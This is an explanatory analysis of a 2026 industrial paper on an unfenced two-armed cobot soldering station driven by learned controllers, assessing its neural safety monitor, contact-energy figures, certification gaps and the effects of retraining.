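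The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for updates before the manufacturer can use it, but no authority does this for an ordinary cobot cell. In the EU, the closest equivalent is the integrator's own risk assessment of foreseen updates. An integrator who wants to avoid later work has a reason to describe those updates too broadly. For example, "any improved policy" would cover almost everything, including a policy trained to handle knives. An integrator can pay a certification body to challenge the plan before the first update. If a supplier hosts the model, the supplier also has to agree to the plan, because the integrator can't test a new version before release unless the supplier holds it back.

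## Assessing one cell: an unfenced soldering station with learned controllers

Most experiments with learned policies take place in laboratories or simulation, with nobody near the arm. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a two-armed cobot that soldered cables to electric motors on a working production line, without a fence, while workers loaded and emptied the cell. The paper gives enough detail for an outsider to judge the cell roughly as an assessor would. All five authors work for Neuromeka, the South Korean company that makes the robot and owns the factory, so the figures are the company's own. The paper was released in April 2026, and a November revision added material on safety and production faults.

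### The station and its controllers

Skilled workers used to do this job by hand. Each motor needs three cables pushed through holes in its circuit board, with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance, and then soldered. One arm has a two-finger gripper and the other carries a soldering iron. A conventional program, the task scheduler, decides which step comes next and plays back pre-taught motions for the repeatable parts of the cycle.

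The scheduler switches control to a neural network for grasping, cable insertion and soldering. For grasping, a network uses images from a wrist camera to correct the gripper's position until the motor's holes face the camera. A fixed routine then lowers the gripper to table height and closes it. For cable insertion and soldering, networks trained on human demonstrations send 20 commands a second. If a cable gets stuck, a load cell under the motor detects the extra force, and the arm backs off a few millimetres and tries again.

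This design is much easier to assess than a VLA that follows instructions. No network can choose the task, and the two networks that insert cables and position the iron can shift the tool but not turn it. The design also worked better than the VLA π0.5, which Kim's group fine-tuned on the same amount of data, less than 20 minutes per task. At cable insertion, π0.5 did worse than a conventional vision system, which succeeded about 65 percent of the time. The group's own controllers succeeded in more than 99 percent of 150 trials at each task.

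### Five hours on the production line

The cell made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes of running time. Three stoppages took another 30 minutes, one because the solder feeder jammed and two because the operator forgot to load cables. Of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations, 322 succeeded. In the other two, a network classified the cable as fully inserted too early, and the cable later came out. The group reports 99.4 percent as the pass rate for products, but that is the success rate for operations. If the two failures affected different motors, 98.1 percent of the motors were good.

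A cycle took 159 s without interruptions, compared with 141 s for a worker. The running time divided by the output was 172 s per motor, about 8 percent more than the uninterrupted cycle.

That agrees with the group's estimate that its safety monitor adds 9 percent to production time. The group recorded the scanner data and robot motion for 10 motors with workers present, then replayed them under different stopping rules. A simpler rule, which stops the arms whenever the scanner registers anything within 0.2 m of the table, added 23 percent. An eight-hour shift would produce about 166 motors with the monitor and 147 with the simpler rule. However, ten motors are less than half an hour of work. A replay also can't show how people would behave around arms that stop more often, because the recorded workers were reacting to the arms as they actually moved.

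### What the safety monitor does

A 3D laser scanner in one corner of the workstation supplies the monitor's data. Software divides the space into 5 cm cubes and marks those that the arms and tools occupy. Ten times a second, a neural network estimates which cubes contain something else, including cubes hidden from the scanner. If these other objects occupy more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone, which covers the working area, the arms stop. If they occupy more than 0.1 percent of the slow-down zone, which reaches 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, the arms slow to 70 percent of normal speed. The arms resume on their own when the zones are clear.

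A hand alone may not stop the arms. The stop zone measures 0.9 by 1.65 by 0.75 m, or 8,910 cubes, so nine cubes must be occupied to trigger a stop. A flat hand 18 cm long and 9 cm wide covers about eight if it lines up with the grid, so the arms might keep moving until the worker's wrist or forearm also enters the zone.

The timing is also tight, because somebody walking at 1.6 m/s crosses a slow-down zone 0.3 m deep in 0.19 s, enough for about two updates. The group also tested a variant in which the stop zone follows each link of the arms. Its inputs to the separation formula include a human speed of 2 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.01 s, and the result is a distance of at least 0.49 m before adding the robot's own travel. The stopping time looks far too short, since stopping an arm from 1 m/s in 0.01 s requires braking at 100 m/s². With a more typical 0.3 s, the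 allowance for the person's movement grows from 0.22 to 0.80 m. In the cell as deployed, the stop zone ends near the working area, so a worker could touch an arm that is still moving, and the cell depends on that contact being harmless.

The network's training data are another weakness. It learned to recognise obstacles from simulated boxes, each at least 30 cm long, that moved around a model of the cell. To reduce false alarms from cables, tubing and gripped motors, the group added about seven minutes of real scans, recorded with nobody present, and labelled them as free of obstacles. Neither set contained a person. The real scans may also have taught the network to ignore small shapes close to the gripper, where a hand is most at risk.

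### The energy analysis

To judge whether contact is harmless, the group calculated the kinetic energy at the end of each robot arm along its recorded paths at the reduced speed. It compared the results with the thresholds in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, which introduced the SARA shield filter. The peak was 0.295 J for one robot arm and 0.167 J for the other. The higher value is 60 percent of the 0.49 J threshold for a person's hand and less than a quarter of the thresholds for the arms (1.3 and 1.5 J) and chest (1.6 J), but it is 2.7 times the 0.11 J threshold for the face.

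In April, the group's table marked face contact as unsafe, yet the text called the system consistent with PFL for all reasonably foreseeable collisions. The November version limits this conclusion to the hands, arms and torso. It adds that the arms could also meet the face threshold if they slowed to about 43 percent of normal speed. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the figure follows from

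$$70\%\times\sqrt{\frac{0.11}{0.295}}\approx 43\%.$$

A movement that takes 10 s at normal speed would then take 23 s with a person nearby, compared with 14 s at 70 percent speed, so the 9 percent estimate would no longer hold.

The group considers face contact unlikely because the robot works between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, below the head of a standing person. But a worker who bends down or leans in to look at a solder joint brings their face into that range, so an assessor would expect the risk assessment to cover face contact.

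The same scaling gives the permitted speed for contacts that the group left out.

| Contact | Threshold | Highest share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt surface | 0.49 J | 90% |
| Chest or upper arm, free, sharp edge | 0.20 J | 58% |
| Face, blunt surface | 0.11 J | 43% |
| Trapped body part, wedge | 0.05 J | 29% |
| Trapped body part, sharp edge | 0.02 J | 18% |

At 70 percent speed, the cell meets only the requirement in the first row. The other rows matter because the gripper could trap a hand when it descends to the table and the motor seat, and because the tip of a soldering iron is not blunt. Even in a blunt contact, 0.295 J produces a peak force of about 210 N on a trapped hand, assuming the hand stiffness of 75,000 N/m used earlier. That is within the limit for a brief impact but above the limit for a sustained clamp.

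The group used SARA shield's thresholds but did not check each motion as SARA shield does, so the energies apply only to the paths the arms took. A low-level motion controller enforces the reduced joint speeds, but an assessor can credit that limit only if it is a certified safety function.

The energy also depends on the monitor. At normal speed, the peak rises from 0.295 J to about 0.60 J, which is above the hand threshold, so if the network misses a worker's hand, the arm may hit it harder than the analysis allows. The network is therefore part of a safety function, at the most demanding usage level in ISO/IEC's scheme.

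The energy analysis also leaves out the heat of the soldering iron, and a protective stop could hold the tip against somebody's hand.

### How much five hours can prove

Kim and colleagues give no rate of dangerous failures for the monitor. In the November version, they describe it as a research prototype, not a certified system, and place full certification outside the scope of their work. The run is too short to supply the missing rate. Five hours and ten minutes without a dangerous failure would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.58 an hour, a bound nearly 600,000 times the PL d limit.

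Counting approaches leads to a similar conclusion. The operator visited the cell every 10 to 20 minutes, or roughly 15 to 31 times. Even if the monitor detected every visit, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9 to 18 percent. Confirming that it missed none would also have required an independent record of when people came near.

### What approval would take

| Item | Needed for approval | If a learned controller is retrained |
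|---|---|---|
| Speed and workspace | Limits on speed, height and reach in a certified safety controller | Stands if the settings are unchanged |
| Contact with the arms | The highest energy possible within those limits, for every link; force and pressure measured at the table, at the motor seat and between the two arms | Stands if based on enforced limits, lapses if based on recorded motion |
| Head and face | A height limit that allows for bending, a screen, or a speed that is safe for the face | Stands |
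| Soldering iron | A guard around the iron and the motor seat; a safe position for the iron after a stop | Stands if the guard is physical |
| Detection of people | A certified sensor, or evidence for the network at the required performance level | Stands for the sensor, lapses for the network |
| Stopping | Stops measured at the highest permitted speed and load, and zones sized to match | Stands |
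| Independence | Tests in which the networks' computer crashes, overloads or sends wrong data | Stands if the computer and its software are unchanged |
| Restart | Automatic restart only if nobody can be in the cell undetected; a manual reset after contact | Stands |
| Product quality | Enough trials to bound the failure rate | Lapses |

The quickest way to get approval is to have a certified scanner or 3D sensor trigger the stop instead of the neural monitor, which could then only slow the arms earlier. Based on the group's replay, a fixed-distance stop would reduce output by about 19 motors a shift, and by more if the certified sensor needed a margin larger than 0.2 m. Neuromeka might recover some of that output by choosing the zones from recorded positions, as Bajrami's group did.

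Workers need access only to load motors and cables and to remove finished motors. An enclosure around the soldering arm, with an opening just large enough for the gripper, would keep the hot tip away from them and cost less than a fence around the whole cell.

A simple extra measure would be to limit the arms to 90 percent of normal speed at all times. If the recorded peak were also the worst case, blunt contact with a hand would then stay within the threshold even when the monitor missed it. Faces and trapped hands would still need other protection.

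The November version also adds a framework that detects eight production faults, such as a missing cable or a motor of the wrong size. It was not active during the factory run. In later tests of 60 trials each, it detected seven of the faults at least 96.7 percent of the time, but soldering failures only 78 percent of the time. To detect foreign objects, a vision-language model compares a photograph of the table with a normal one while the arm waits to unload a finished motor. If a worker puts down a knife just after the photograph is taken, the model can't detect it until the next cycle. The group doesn't treat foreign objects as critical, because the grasping network ignores anything that doesn't resemble a motor. An integrator could not rely on this check to keep sharp objects away from the gripper.

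### What retraining would affect

In this cell, unlike in most, a new policy can affect the person detector, because the monitor learned to tell the robot from other objects using the motion of the old controllers. Its simulated scans were based on logged robot paths, and the real ones were recorded while the system worked. If a retrained grasping network approached motors from a new angle, the monitor would receive arm positions and shadows unlike those in its training data. It might stop the arms unnecessarily or, worse, fail to detect a hand behind the gripper. Neuromeka would therefore have to retest the monitor after retraining a controller, even if the monitor's weights were unchanged, whereas a certified scanner would not need retesting.

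Production data could reveal some of the effects of an update. *ROBOGATE* (2026) proposes a checklist for learned policies before they enter a production cell: run a simulated test suite over the robot's expected conditions, require the policy to pass all five performance measures together, check the predicted risk and review known failures. After release, software tracks the success rate over the last 100 cycles and issues a warning if it falls by 5 percent and a critical alert if it falls by 10 percent.

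In the soldering cell, 100 motors take almost five hours. A complete breakdown would trigger the warning after about five motors, but if the failure rate rose from 1 to 4 percent, the success rate would usually stay above the warning level. The success rate also doesn't measure danger to people, so Neuromeka would need to log protective stops, contacts and peak speeds for each controller version.
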